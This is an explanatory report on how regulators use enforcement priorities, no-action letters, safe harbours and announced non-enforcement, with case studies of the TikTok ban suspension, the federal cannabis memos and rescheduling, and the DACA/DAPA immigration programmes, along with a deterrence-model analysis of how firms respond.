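# Enforcement priorities and deliberate non-enforcement as instruments of AI regulation

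## How the choice of what to enforce changes what a law does

Enforcement discretion is an authority's freedom to decide which violations of a law to investigate, charge or penalise. Every regulator has some and mostly uses it quietly, one case at a time. It becomes a policy instrument when the regulator announces in advance what it will pursue, what it will leave alone and on what conditions. The text of the law does not change, but the people bound by it expect different treatment and plan accordingly. Governments have dealt with artificial intelligence in this way since 2017, with measures ranging from a letter to one lender to an export rule for AI chips that stood for 22 months without being enforced. The practice is far older than AI. The law and research described here come mostly from the United States.

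An authority has to choose because there are more violations than its staff can pursue. "An agency generally cannot act against each technical violation," Justice Rehnquist wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading American decision on the subject. Nielson (2018), in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, reports that in fiscal 2016 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which polices truck and bus safety, conducted almost 8,000 investigations, found violations in nearly every one, and issued about 4,400 notices of claim, which open penalty cases. In more than 3,000 investigations, the agency probably found a violation but did not seek a penalty.

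Some violations go unenforced partly because staff are scarce, but also because legislators write general prohibitions and cannot foresee every situation they will cover. Nielson borrows an example from the judge Stephanos Bibas, in which a ban on knives in schools covers an adult waving a switchblade but also a child who has brought a kitchen knife to cut a birthday cake, whom hardly anyone would want a prosecutor to charge.

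When a regulator announces in advance that it won't enforce a law, it affects every firm the law covers, whereas quietly overlooking a violation affects only one firm, after the fact. *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes an unusually clear example from early 2025. A 2024 statute barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the video app TikTok while the Chinese company ByteDance owned it, with penalties of $5,000 per user. When the statute took effect on 19 January, Apple and Google pulled the app from their stores, and the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai cut off service. Oracle and Akamai restored service that evening, apparently because the incoming Trump administration had informally assured them that it would protect them. The new president then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the statute for 75 days. Congress had not changed the statute,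 but Apple and Google also restored the app in February, after the attorney general wrote to them.

### The instruments, from one case to everyone

Regulators have several ways of holding back, and they differ in whom they protect and for how long.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What the agency promises | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining one case | One party, for past conduct | Usually nothing; the agency simply does not proceed | The agency may reopen the matter until the time limit for suing runs out |
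| No-action letter | A named applicant and the conduct it described | The agency or its staff does not intend to act | Expiry, withdrawal, or a change in the facts |
| Safe harbour | Anyone who meets stated conditions | No liability, or no pursuit | The firm stops meeting the conditions, or the authority repeals the safe harbour |
| Priority memo | Officials directly, firms only by inference | Nothing to any firm, though low-ranked violations are less likely to draw attention | A new memo replaces it |
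| Grace period | Everyone under a new duty | No penalties before a fixed date | By itself, on that date |
| Categorical non-enforcement | Everyone, or a whole class, with no look at individual cases | No enforcement of the rule | Reversal by the same or a later administration, repeal of the rule, or a court order |

The effect of non-enforcement depends largely on whether the conduct stays illegal. A legislature that enacts a safe harbour or a grace period can remove the liability itself. When an agency only announces one, or uses any of the other four instruments, the conduct remains illegal, and states, private plaintiffs, other agencies and later administrations may still act on it.

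Some of Nielson's examples show how narrow the terms can be. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, adopted a policy that let staff issue a no-action letter only for an innovative product that promised consumers a substantial benefit, and only where it was substantially uncertain how existing rules applied. The letter did not bind the bureau, which could also require the applicant to share data. The Mine Safety and Health Administration once gave a whole industry what was in effect a safe harbour. It had required coal mines to stock a particular emergency breathing device, but the manufacturers could not deliver in time, so it told all the mines that inspectors would not cite them as long as they could show they had placed an order.

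An agency can also set its priorities in a standing manual. The Federal Aviation Administration, in a published order, tells its staff to reserve legal action for conduct that is, for example, intentional, reckless or repeated, and to handle most other breaches by bringing the operator back into compliance. An airline can get some idea of its risk of legal action from the order, but the agency has not promised it any particular treatment.

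A grace period can be hard to distinguish from categorical non-enforcement. The TikTok suspension always had an end date, which moved from 5 April 2025 to 19 June and then to mid-September. A suspension that the executive can renew whenever it lapses is a grace period in form only. The statute provided a genuine grace period, a single 90-day extension available if the president certified to Congress that a binding sale was under way, but Trump did not use it.

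### What a firm weighs

Economists predict how a firm will respond with the deterrence model, which goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. In its simplest form, a firm that weighs only money complies when

*c* < *p* × *F*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the probability of a penalty and *F* the size of the penalty. Suppose compliance costs $2 million and the fine is $10 million. If the firm puts the probability of a fine at 30%, the expected fine is $3 million and it complies. At 10% the expected fine is $1 million, and it breaks the law. The switch comes at 20%.

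Announcing that a violation is now a lower enforcement priority changes only *p*. In this example, a fall from 30% to 10% weakens the law as much as cutting the fine from $10 million to about $3.3 million would, but it doesn't require a vote by the legislature.

Suppose a state can also fine the firm $10 million for the same conduct, and the probability that it does is 15%. With the federal probability still at 10%, the state adds $1.5 million to the expected fines, bringing them to $2.5 million, and complying is again cheaper than risking the fines. A firm that fully believed a federal promise never to act would expect only the state's $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of complying. But with the state present, complying is cheaper as long as the federal probability stays above 5%. The effect of a federal promise therefore depends heavily on who else can bring a case.

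Published figures for technology law put the switching point much lower. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that bringing a system into line with the EU's AI Act can cost as much as €400,000, against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. At a fine of €35 million, compliance pays once the probability of punishment is just above 1%, although that amount is a ceiling for the gravest breaches and most violations would draw far less. For India's data protection law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a compliance cost of 100 million rupees against a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a further 1 billion in lost reputation. It finds that the firm complies whenever the combined probability of breach and punishment exceeds 2.9%. The inputs are illustrative, but they support the inference that when fines are this large, raising them further adds little,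 and compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect and punish. A regulator can therefore relax enforcement a good deal before such a firm stops complying. Giving a violation lower priority in a memo may leave *p* at 5%, which is still above the threshold, while an express promise not to enforce can reduce it to nearly zero.

A firm may face the same probability of a penalty, *p*, whether an agency has too few inspectors or has promised not to enforce the law. The firm then makes the same calculation in either case, but the agency can withdraw its promise in a day, while hiring and training inspectors takes longer.

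The model leaves out several reasons why firms comply or fail to comply. Reputation is easy to add, as the Indian example does, and so are civil suits by customers or competitors, which a regulator's promise not to enforce does not stop. Habit is harder to add. Many firms comply because they always have, or because their staff think one should obey the law, and an announcement of non-enforcement may not change their behaviour for years. Others break rules they have never understood. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written before the EU's present data protection regulation, gives the standard arithmetic (a 1% chance of a €1 million fine is an expected loss of €10,000) but adds that firms which only lack information respond better to guidance than to threats. Penalties can even backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a well-known study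 by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine, because they took it as a price for permission.

The TikTok companies do not fit the simple version well either. In *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (2025), Rozenshtein points out that the hosting companies faced far larger potential fines than the app stores. Hosting kept the service running for all 170 million American users, which at $5,000 per user comes to $850 billion, while a store added to its liability only when someone downloaded or updated the app. Yet the hosts resumed service before the stores did. If the companies had considered only expected fines, the stores should have returned first, unless the hosts thought later enforcement was much less likely than the stores did.

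### How long a promise protects

A new administration can still seek penalties for violations that the previous one let pass, because the U.S. Code's *Time for commencing proceedings* (2021) gives the government five years from the date a claim first accrues to sue for a civil penalty, unless Congress has provided otherwise. In 2013 the Supreme Court held unanimously that in a fraud case the five years run from the fraud, not from its discovery, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2013) explained. That helps defendants, but the five-year period is still longer than a four-year presidential term. The government can sue over a violation on the first day of a term for a year after the term ends, and over one on the last day for five years.

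A prudent firm therefore has to estimate *p* over the whole five years. If the firm from the example faces no state enforcement and fully trusts the federal promise until the next election, it still has to consider what the next administration will do. If it sees a 25% chance that the next administration will sue over this year's conduct, the expected fine is $2.5 million and compliance is still cheaper. The promise changes the firm's behaviour only if the firm puts that chance below 20%.

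The firm usually could not hold the government to its promise, according to an account that Rozenshtein takes from the legal scholar Zachary Price. Courts have sometimes protected people after officials told them their conduct was lawful. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), for example, the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to testify after officials led them to think they had a privilege to stay silent. But courts have generally refused to protect people whom officials told only that they would not prosecute, even where the result was plainly unfair. If such promises were binding, a president could suspend any statute by promising not to enforce it. Judges also ask whether the reliance was reasonable, and they are likely to apply that test more strictly to a company with a large legal department.

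The Trump administration tried to give the TikTok companies firmer protection. In the letters of 5 April 2025 that make up the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi told each company that it had committed no violation and incurred no liability. She also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for the period covered, relying on her power to settle litigation. Her letters of the same day to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft did not include this statement. Rozenshtein argues in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that even the stronger wording would probably not bind a future administration. Akamai had itself warned investors in February 2025, before the letters, that it had "no assurance" against liability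 if the politics changed.

*Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban*, from the newsletter Executive Functions, takes the harsher view that the companies' confidence that nobody would prosecute them had no bearing on whether they were obeying the law. Rozenshtein adds that because the president can revoke a promise not to enforce the law at any moment, the promise gives the White House leverage over the companies in unrelated matters.

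### What courts will review

A later administration may undo a promise not to enforce, and whether anyone else can undo it sooner depends in most cases on *Heckler v. Chaney*. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration to act, arguing that the states were using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved. The agency refused. It said that its authority was unclear and that it would decline to use it in any case, because it saw no serious danger to public health and no blatant fraud. An appeals court called the refusal irrational and ordered the agency to carry out its duties.

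The Supreme Court reversed. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs challenges to federal agencies, generally lets people harmed by an agency's action or failure to act go to court, but it exempts matters "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court held that a decision not to enforce is presumptively exempt. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that such a decision depends on how the agency should spend its resources and whether it is likely to win, which judges are poorly placed to assess. He added that an agency that refuses to act does not coerce anyone, and that the choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

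The Court set some limits on the presumption and left others undecided. Congress can displace it by giving the agency guidelines to follow. In an earlier case about union elections, the statute provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation, which was definite enough for a court to apply. In a footnote, the Court expressed no opinion on cases where an agency refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, or adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its statutory duties. It also did not decide claims that a refusal violates someone's constitutional rights. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, read it as also leaving open cases where an agency refuses to enforce a regulation that it lawfully issued and that is still in effect. He added that courts could surely review non-enforcement given in return for a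 bribe.

Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption "fundamentally at odds with rule-of-law principles". He would have let courts review refusals to enforce like any other agency action, and defer to the agency where it was honestly rationing its resources. His approach would lead to a different result where an agency gave no reason for refusing, or a bad one.

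Lower courts have since made some use of the gaps. In *Cook v. FDA* (2013), Nielson notes, the appeals court in Washington let prisoners challenge the same agency over imported execution drugs, because Congress had spelled out when the agency must determine whether an import appeared to violate the law. The same court had earlier accepted that it may sometimes review a general enforcement policy rather than a single decision, on the reasoning that a general policy more often rests on a reading of the statute, which judges can check, than on the facts of a case. The presumption against review therefore protects narrow instruments more securely than broad ones. A separate test, which matters for the chip export rule, is whether a broad announcement is legally a new rule that the agency should have put out for public comment. The President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully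 executed is a further limit, though its reach is uncertain.

It is often hard to find a plaintiff who can challenge a decision not to enforce a law. A company can ordinarily challenge an agency's fine in court, but private parties generally have no right to demand the prosecution of someone else.

### How agencies decide

Because courts play little part in these decisions, the agency's own procedure matters more, and until recently few people had studied it. Nielson surveyed nine federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how government works, and interviewed officials at four of them. He distinguished waivers, exemptions and prosecutorial discretion. An agency grants a waiver when Congress has expressly allowed it to excuse someone from a duty, and an exemption when it relies on more general powers. Prosecutorial discretion applies to violations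 already committed.

The agencies differed widely in how many requests they received and how many they granted. The pipeline and hazardous materials regulator received about 16,000 requests for exemptions a year and granted 70% to 85% of them. The office that oversees employee benefit plans typically received fewer than 100, and had granted none in 2017 by the end of July. The truck safety agency approved nearly every request for a waiver. The mine safety agency approved around 36%, though mines withdrew many of the others. Companies had used the consumer finance bureau's no-action letters only once, and had never used its parallel programme for trying out new disclosures. Officials wanted companies to use these programmes and were unsure why they didn't, but suspected that firms disliked the publicity or did not want to pay to go first.

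Agencies' procedures for granting waivers and exemptions varied just as much. A mine that wants to depart from a safety standard must show that its alternative is at least as safe, or that the standard itself would make that mine more dangerous. The mine safety agency publishes the petition, takes comments, sends investigators to the site and decides after about nine months on average. The losing side can appeal. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau almost never publishes its decisions, because tax law protects the applicants' information. Across agencies, though, officials seldom granted waivers or exemptions that nobody had requested, and people seldom sued over the outcome; aviation officials could remember one lawsuit.

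Nielson learned much less about prosecutorial discretion. Four of the nine agencies skipped that part of the survey, presumably because they did not want to publicize the violations they let pass. Some of the answers he received seem inconsistent with other evidence. The alcohol and tobacco bureau answered "no" when he asked whether it ever declined to pursue known violations, but its interview suggested that investigators occasionally did. Mine safety officials insisted that inspectors must cite every violation, then told him about the breathing devices. The survey covers only agencies that chose to reply, none of them concerned with AI, and Nielson himself calls it preliminary. Still, an agency that does not think it is exercising discretion is unlikely to have written rules for doing so.

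Nielson concludes that "non-enforcement" covers too many practices to judge as a whole. He worries most when an agency acts on its own initiative, under vague standards and without public comment, and least when it answers a formal request under neutral criteria after hearing from the public. By these criteria, a sweeping suspension that nobody formally requested is among the more dangerous kinds, regardless of its merits. He also discusses legal scholar Richard Epstein's warning that agencies may write rules too broadly because they know they can later excuse whomever they like. Nielson argues that large companies would cope with such a system better than small ones. Alcohol and tobacco officials did hear mostly from larger manufacturers, but they thought small ones might simply need fewer exceptions.

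The agencies had a reasonable objection to tighter criteria. The benefits office told Nielson that an application may depend on one small detail, and that rigid criteria would lead it to refuse deserving applicants and approve undeserving ones. Nielson accepts that some flexibility has to remain. His main proposal is that when an agency has granted many similar requests, it should treat the pattern as a sign that the rule is wrong and consider changing it for everyone.

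## Cannabis: federal memos that let state markets grow

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 makes it a federal crime to grow, sell or possess marijuana anywhere in the United States. Congress put the drug in Schedule I, the strictest of the Act's five lists, which is for substances with no accepted medical use. States cannot change federal law, but they can drop their own penalties. Nearly all of them now permit some medical use, and 24 states and the District of Columbia have also lifted certain criminal prohibitions on recreational use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). Thousands of licensed companies opened while the federal ban stood. For most of that time, their main protection was a series of memos that set enforcement priorities for federal prosecutors.

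### From patients to companies

In the first memo, *Investigations and Prosecutions in States Authorizing the Medical Use of Marijuana*, Deputy Attorney General David Ogden (2009) told the chief federal prosecutors in states that allowed medical marijuana not to focus resources on people "in clear and unambiguous compliance" with state medical marijuana laws. His examples were cancer patients and the caregivers who supply them. Businesses that unlawfully sold marijuana for profit remained a priority, and the memo listed signs of trafficking, including firearms, sales to minors and more cash than a lawful operation would hold.

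States read the Ogden memo as more permissive than its text. The legal scholar Robert Mikos, in Vanderbilt University's *Jeff Sessions Rescinds Obama-Era Enforcement Guidance* (2018), explains that most states with medical marijuana laws had until then expected patients to grow their own or have a caregiver do it. Many thought companies would serve patients better but feared that large suppliers would be easy targets for federal agents. Only three states allowed commercial supply in 2008, but by the end of 2017, all 30 states with medical marijuana laws and the District of Columbia did. Mikos attributes this change to the memo. The timing is consistent with his explanation, although public opinion was also shifting and a second, more permissive memo was issued halfway through the period.

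The Justice Department first tried to correct the impression. Several jurisdictions had considered approving large-scale cultivation, and some federal prosecutors had sent them letters in reply. In June 2011, the department told prosecutors that these letters were entirely consistent with Ogden's memo. It still treated the size of an operation as a sign of whether the operation was trafficking.

It changed its approach after voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana in 2012. Cole (2013), in *Guidance Regarding Marijuana Enforcement*, a memo by Ogden's successor James Cole, told prosecutors to concentrate on conduct that interfered with any of eight federal priorities, which were to prevent:

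- distribution to minors
- revenue going to criminal enterprises, gangs and cartels
- diversion from states where marijuana was legal to other states
- the use of state-authorised activity as a cover for trafficking other drugs or for other crimes
- violence and the use of firearms in growing and selling
- drugged driving and other harm to public health
- growing on public land
- possession or use on federal property

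Cole also told prosecutors not to treat an operation's size or profit motive alone as evidence that it threatened these priorities. This gave a large company with a state licence some reason to expect that prosecutors would not act against it.

### A condition the states had to meet

Federal restraint depended on states regulating cannabis well, which no company could ensure by itself. Cole wrote that he expected states to run "strong and effective regulatory and enforcement systems", with enough money and willingness to make them work. If a state's controls were too weak, the federal government might challenge its whole regulatory structure in court, as well as prosecute individuals. A careful shop was therefore more exposed to federal action in a badly regulated state than in a strict one.

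This gave states a reason to write the federal priorities into their own law. A state that wanted to keep its market could track plants to stop them from leaving the state, keep shops away from schools, and screen licence applicants for criminal ties. The federal government could get much of this regulation without passing a statute or paying inspectors. Companies also had an interest in the regulation, since a scandal at one could bring federal attention to the rest.

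But it was unclear how anyone would judge whether a state had met the condition. In written questions published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Senator Charles Grassley asked whether the department would set specific, quantifiable measures for each priority and, if not, how it would know whether its "trust but verify" policy had worked. Cole's memo contained no such measures. Prosecutors were to weigh each case on its facts, so a state could not be sure it had done enough.

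### What the Treasury asked of banks

Licensed companies still had trouble opening bank accounts, because handling the proceeds of a federal crime can expose a bank to money-laundering charges. In February 2014 Cole told prosecutors to apply the same eight priorities to financial crimes. On the same day the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, said in *BSA Expectations Regarding Marijuana-Related Businesses* (2014) that a bank should check a customer's licence with the state, review the licence application, learn the business's normal level of sales, and keep watching for suspicious activity.

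A bank also had to file a suspicious activity report on every marijuana customer, licensed or not, because the money came from a federal crime. FinCEN created three types of report. A bank filed a "Marijuana Limited" report, with little more than names and addresses, on a customer that seemed to comply with state law and did not involve any of Cole's priorities. It filed a detailed "Marijuana Priority" report on a customer that seemed to break state law or involve one of those priorities, and a "Marijuana Termination" report when it closed an account to keep its own controls effective. The warning signs included revenue far above that of local competitors and, for customers hiding their trade behind a vague company name, cash deposits that smelled of marijuana.

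Private banks thus had to use Cole's list of priorities for prosecutors as a checklist when investigating their customers, and report what they found. FinCEN also said its own enforcement would focus on systemic or significant failures rather than isolated lapses. This reassured banks somewhat, though the underlying law had not changed for them either.

### The withdrawal in 2018

On 4 January 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew all of the Justice Department's marijuana guidance in a memo of about one page, *Marijuana Enforcement* (Sessions, 2018). The memo rescinded five documents, including the Ogden memo, both general Cole memos and Cole's banking memo. Sessions called them unnecessary and told prosecutors to return to the general principles that had governed federal charging decisions since 1980. The Justice Department described the change as a "return to the rule of law".

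Sessions did not order anyone to prosecute licensed companies, and no general crackdown followed. The federal prosecutor for Colorado announced that his office would carry on as before. Mikos had expected this because, by his rough estimate, the country already had 5,000 licensed suppliers, more than 600 of them in Colorado, and federal prosecutors lacked the staff to pursue so many. Some prosecutors also hoped to run for office in the states where they worked. In April 2018 President Trump assured Senator Cory Gardner of Colorado, who had been blocking Justice Department nominees in protest, that the change would not affect his state's industry. William Barr, nominated to succeed Sessions, told senators in January 2019 that he would not go after companies that had relied on the Cole memo.

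Federal sentences for marijuana trafficking kept falling, as they had for years, but this is weak evidence about licensed companies because many of those cases involved smuggling across the Mexican border. The banking figures are more direct evidence. Mikos thought the withdrawal might drive some banks out of the market, and wondered whether FinCEN's guidance could survive when it was based on a memo that no longer applied. The guidance stayed in force, and by FinCEN's published counts the number of banks and credit unions serving marijuana businesses rose from roughly 400 in early 2018 to more than 600 a year later.

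Investors were more selective. In August 2018, the drinks company Constellation Brands agreed to invest about $4 billion in Canopy Growth, a Canadian producer, shortly before recreational sales became legal across Canada. The main American stock exchanges would not list companies that grew or sold marijuana in the United States, which limited how much those companies could raise.

In terms of the deterrence model, Sessions's withdrawal of the memos in 2018 barely changed the probability of a penalty. The memos had let the industry grow for several years, so prosecuting it would have taken more staff and met more political opposition than in 2009.

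### Why the spending rider gave firmer protection

Medical suppliers also had protection that Sessions could not withdraw. In December 2014, Congress attached a rider to the Justice Department's funding law that barred the department from using the money to prevent listed states from "implementing their own State laws" on medical marijuana. Congress has renewed the rider in every budget cycle since.

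The leading decision on what the Justice Department spending limit means is *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court heard ten consolidated cases. One group of defendants had allegedly run four marijuana stores in the Los Angeles area and nine indoor growing sites. Another faced charges over more than 30,000 plants on 60 acres near Fresno. The defendants asked the courts to dismiss the charges or to stop the department from spending money on the prosecutions.

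The department replied that prosecuting individuals did not prevent a state from implementing anything, since the department had taken no action against the state itself. Judge O'Scannlain rejected this. He reasoned that when a state permits conduct, the practical effect is that people can engage in it without being prosecuted, and a federal prosecution removes that effect. He also held that the defendants could raise the point themselves, because the Constitution allows the government to spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and someone facing prison because of unauthorised spending is injured enough to challenge it.

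Some defendants argued that the rider protected every licensed supplier unless no one could reasonably dispute that its conduct fell outside state law. The court read the rider more narrowly, as covering only the state rules that authorise medical marijuana, so anyone who broke any state condition on its use, distribution, possession or cultivation had acted without authorisation and could be prosecuted. It sent the cases back for hearings on whether each defendant had strictly complied. The First Circuit, the appeals court for part of New England, later declined to require perfect compliance in *United States v. Bilodeau* (2022), but it let the prosecution go ahead because the growers had used their state registration as cover for illegal sales.

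Some defendants have met the demanding test of strict compliance. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Pisarski* (2020), two men had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to grow and sell marijuana when Congress passed the rider. The trial judge postponed sentencing, found that they had strictly complied with California law, and barred the government from spending more on the case. The appeals court agreed. A defendant could not have obtained such an order under the Cole memo, because it was only advice to prosecutors and created no rights for defendants.

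The rider covers only the Justice Department and only medical marijuana. It leaves the conduct illegal, and O'Scannlain warned that Congress could restore the money "tomorrow, a year from now, or four years from now", after which prosecutors could charge earlier offences within the usual five-year limitation period. Congress has nonetheless renewed the rider steadily. Marijuana Moment, a news site on cannabis policy, reported that congressional leaders kept it in their spending agreement of January 2026. *Senate Panel Proposes Extending State Medical Marijuana Protections* (Angell, 2026) reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed in November to continue it.

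### How little anyone could rely on the memos

Ogden and Cole had both warned in their memos that prosecution was still possible. Ogden wrote that his guidance did not "legalize" marijuana and that even clear compliance with state law was no defence. Cole wrote that nobody could rely on his memo to create any rights, and that prosecutors could still bring a case that involved none of the eight priorities if it served an important federal interest.

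Those warnings all but ruled out entrapment by estoppel, a narrow defence for people who reasonably relied on a government official's assurance that their conduct was lawful. The witnesses in *Raley v. Ohio* had such an assurance, but marijuana sellers had only memos that described their trade as a serious federal crime. The defence is hard to win even with a more personal assurance. Charles Lynch, who ran a dispensary in Morro Bay, California, testified that he had called the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) before opening and that an official had told him the matter was up to cities and counties. A jury convicted him in 2008. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2018 but sent the case back for a finding on whether he had complied with state law, which would decide whether the rider protected him.

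The memos also did not stop others from enforcing federal law. Federal racketeering law lets private plaintiffs sue for triple damages when a pattern of certain crimes, including drug dealing, harms their business or property. In 2017 the Tenth Circuit allowed two Colorado landowners to bring such a claim against a licensed grower next door, over the smell and the lower value of their land. A jury found for the grower in 2018, but only after more than three years of litigation.

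Bankruptcy courts often turned away people in the cannabis industry. In 2015 an appeals panel in the same circuit upheld the dismissal of a case brought by a Colorado couple who grew marijuana under a state licence and rented space to a dispensary. A trustee has to take charge of a bankrupt's property, and could not have handled the couple's without breaking federal law.

For most companies, tax mattered more than either. Section 280E of the tax code denies ordinary business deductions to anyone trafficking in a Schedule I or II drug, though sellers may still subtract the cost of the goods. Suppose a marijuana shop takes in $1 million, pays $600,000 for its stock and spends $300,000 on rent and wages. Another retailer with the same $100,000 profit would owe $21,000 at the federal corporate rate of 21%. The marijuana shop cannot deduct rent and wages, so it is taxed on $400,000 and owes $84,000,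 or 84% of its profit. The government in effect collected a heavy penalty every year from companies its prosecutors had agreed to leave alone.

### Changing the law itself

Only a change in the drug's legal status could remove the tax penalty. In May 2024, the Justice Department proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III, a less restrictive list for drugs with accepted medical uses, but it did not finish doing so. On 23 April 2026, following an executive order by President Trump, the Justice Department (2026) immediately moved marijuana under state medical licences and in products approved by the Food and Drug Administration to Schedule III. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require, which let him skip the usual hearings and findings.

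A state-licensed medical company can now register with the DEA and trade lawfully under the Controlled Substances Act. Companies that applied within 60 days could keep operating while they waited, and Section 280E no longer applies to holders of state medical licences. The Congressional Research Service notes that a registered company may not need the spending rider. The company may still be breaking a separate law against selling unapproved drugs across state lines. Many criminal penalties also stay the same because Congress wrote them for marijuana specifically rather than tying them to its schedule, as the Service explained in June.

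The recreational trade gained nothing from the order and still depends on prosecutors' restraint. Many companies sell to both markets, some under a single state licence. In questions published by the Office of Rep. Omar, members of the House asked how the new rules and the tax relief would apply to these companies. The DEA has held a separate hearing on moving all marijuana to Schedule III and filed its final brief in November. Recreational sales would remain illegal under federal law even if all marijuana were moved.

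Registration has also brought the medical companies under closer federal control than the memos did. At the end of October the DEA registered more than 900 dispensaries in seven states and gave other applicants until 29 November to clean up their supply chains (Hasse, 2026, *Uncle Sam Just Signed Off on 900 Medical Marijuana Dispensaries*). Companies sued over the restrictions. The agency answered that its new guidance had "changed nothing", which the companies disputed in briefs (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*). Three Republican-led states supported the companies. On 25 November a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the restrictions (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*). By 4 December an industry group was advising companies to withdraw their applications (Angell, 2026, *Cannabis companies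 should withdraw DEA applications, industry group says*).

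## Immigration: enforcement priorities, deferred action and the courts

The federal memos gave cannabis companies only a lower chance of prosecution. The Obama administration went further in immigration by inviting people to apply for a promise that the government would not deport them for a fixed period. Recipients could also get work permits. States sued, and the litigation shows better than any other how American courts distinguish setting priorities from suspending a statute.

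### Ranking cases and deferring them

In 2014 about 11.3 million people were in the United States unlawfully, and Congress had funded the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to deport fewer than 400,000 people a year. At that rate, deporting them all would have taken at least 28 years even if nobody else had arrived. These figures come from *Prioritizing and Deferring Removal of Certain Aliens Unlawfully Present* (2014), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Congress had also instructed DHS to set national enforcement priorities.

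DHS did so in a November 2014 priority memo. The top priority was suspected terrorists, gang members, people convicted of serious crimes and people caught crossing the border. The second was recent arrivals and people with lesser convictions, and the third was anyone with a recent deportation order. Officers could still deport someone outside these groups if a field office director thought it would serve "an important federal interest", much the same exception as Cole had made for marijuana.

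Deferred action is a decision not to seek a particular person's removal for a set period. It gives the person no immigration status, and the government can revoke it at any time. Officials developed the practice without express authority from Congress. In a 1973 letter to Leon Wildes, John Lennon's immigration lawyer, they described it as a way to avoid deportations that would be "unconscionable" on humanitarian grounds. From 1997 they also opened it to whole classes of people, including spouses abused by American citizens, victims of human trafficking, and foreign students whose courses Hurricane Katrina had interrupted. Congress knew about these programmes and sometimes built on them. In 2000 it made some children of abused spouses eligible for deferred action after they turned 21.

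### Who qualified for DACA and DAPA, and what they received

DHS announced Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) in June 2012, after Congress failed to pass the DREAM Act, which would have given many of the same people legal status. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA)* (2025), applicants must have arrived before they turned 16, lived in the country since June 2007 and been under 31 in June 2012. They must also be in school, have finished school or have served in the military, and must not have a serious criminal record. Recipients get two years of deferred action, which they can renew.

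In November 2014 DHS tried to expand DACA and to add Deferred Action for Parents of Americans and Lawful Permanent Residents (DAPA). Parents could apply if they had lived in the country since before January 2010, had a child who was a citizen or permanent resident, and were not an enforcement priority. About four million people might have qualified for three years of deferred action.

Both programmes gave recipients more than a reprieve from deportation. Under a 1981 regulation, anyone with deferred action can apply for a work permit by showing economic need, and employers break the law if they knowingly hire someone without one. Time spent under deferred action also does not count as "unlawful presence", and people who leave after more than a year of unlawful presence generally cannot return for ten years. DHS described recipients as "lawfully present" for the period, which could make them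 eligible for Social Security and, in Texas, for a state-subsidised driving licence.

DHS promised to consider every application individually, and whether it did so in practice became one of the main factual disputes. By the end of 2014 officials had accepted about 723,000 DACA applications for review and had denied around 5%. When the trial judge asked how many of the refused applicants had met all the criteria, the government's lawyers gave no number. The judge concluded that the promise of individual review was a pretext. But a low refusal rate is weak evidence by itself, because people who expect a refusal have good reason not to apply and reveal their address to the government. DHS also produced a few examples of discretionary refusals, such as applicants it suspected of belonging to gangs.

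### The Justice Department's tests

The Office of Legal Counsel approved the priority memo and DAPA the day before President Obama announced them. It acknowledged that the limits on enforcement discretion "are not clearly defined", but drew four principles from *Heckler v. Chaney* and the Constitution:

- An agency's reasons should lie within its expertise, such as how best to use scarce staff.
- Its choices must fit the policy Congress enacted, and may not rewrite the law to suit the executive's preferences.
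- It may not abandon its statutory duties altogether, a situation that *Heckler* had left undecided.
- Officials should normally keep the power to decide individual cases.

The priority memo easily passed legal review because it followed Congress's instruction to rank criminals by the severity of their crimes and did not rule out deportation for anyone.

DAPA needed more justification because it openly tolerated continuing violations, carried benefits and invited people to apply. The office answered that the work permits rested on separate statutory authority, and that application fees would cover nearly all the costs, so the programme would not take money from enforcement. It also argued that DAPA served a purpose Congress shared, because immigration law already lets adult citizens sponsor their parents for permanent residence and DAPA would keep families together while they waited. To defend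 the programme's size, the office cited Family Fairness, a 1990 programme that it estimated had covered a similar proportion of the undocumented population, about four in ten.

The office applied the same tests and rejected a proposed programme for the parents of DACA recipients. Those parents had no special prospect of a visa, and their children had no lawful status. The office saw no clear stopping point if one grant of deferred action could justify another, because the relatives of those relatives could then request it too.

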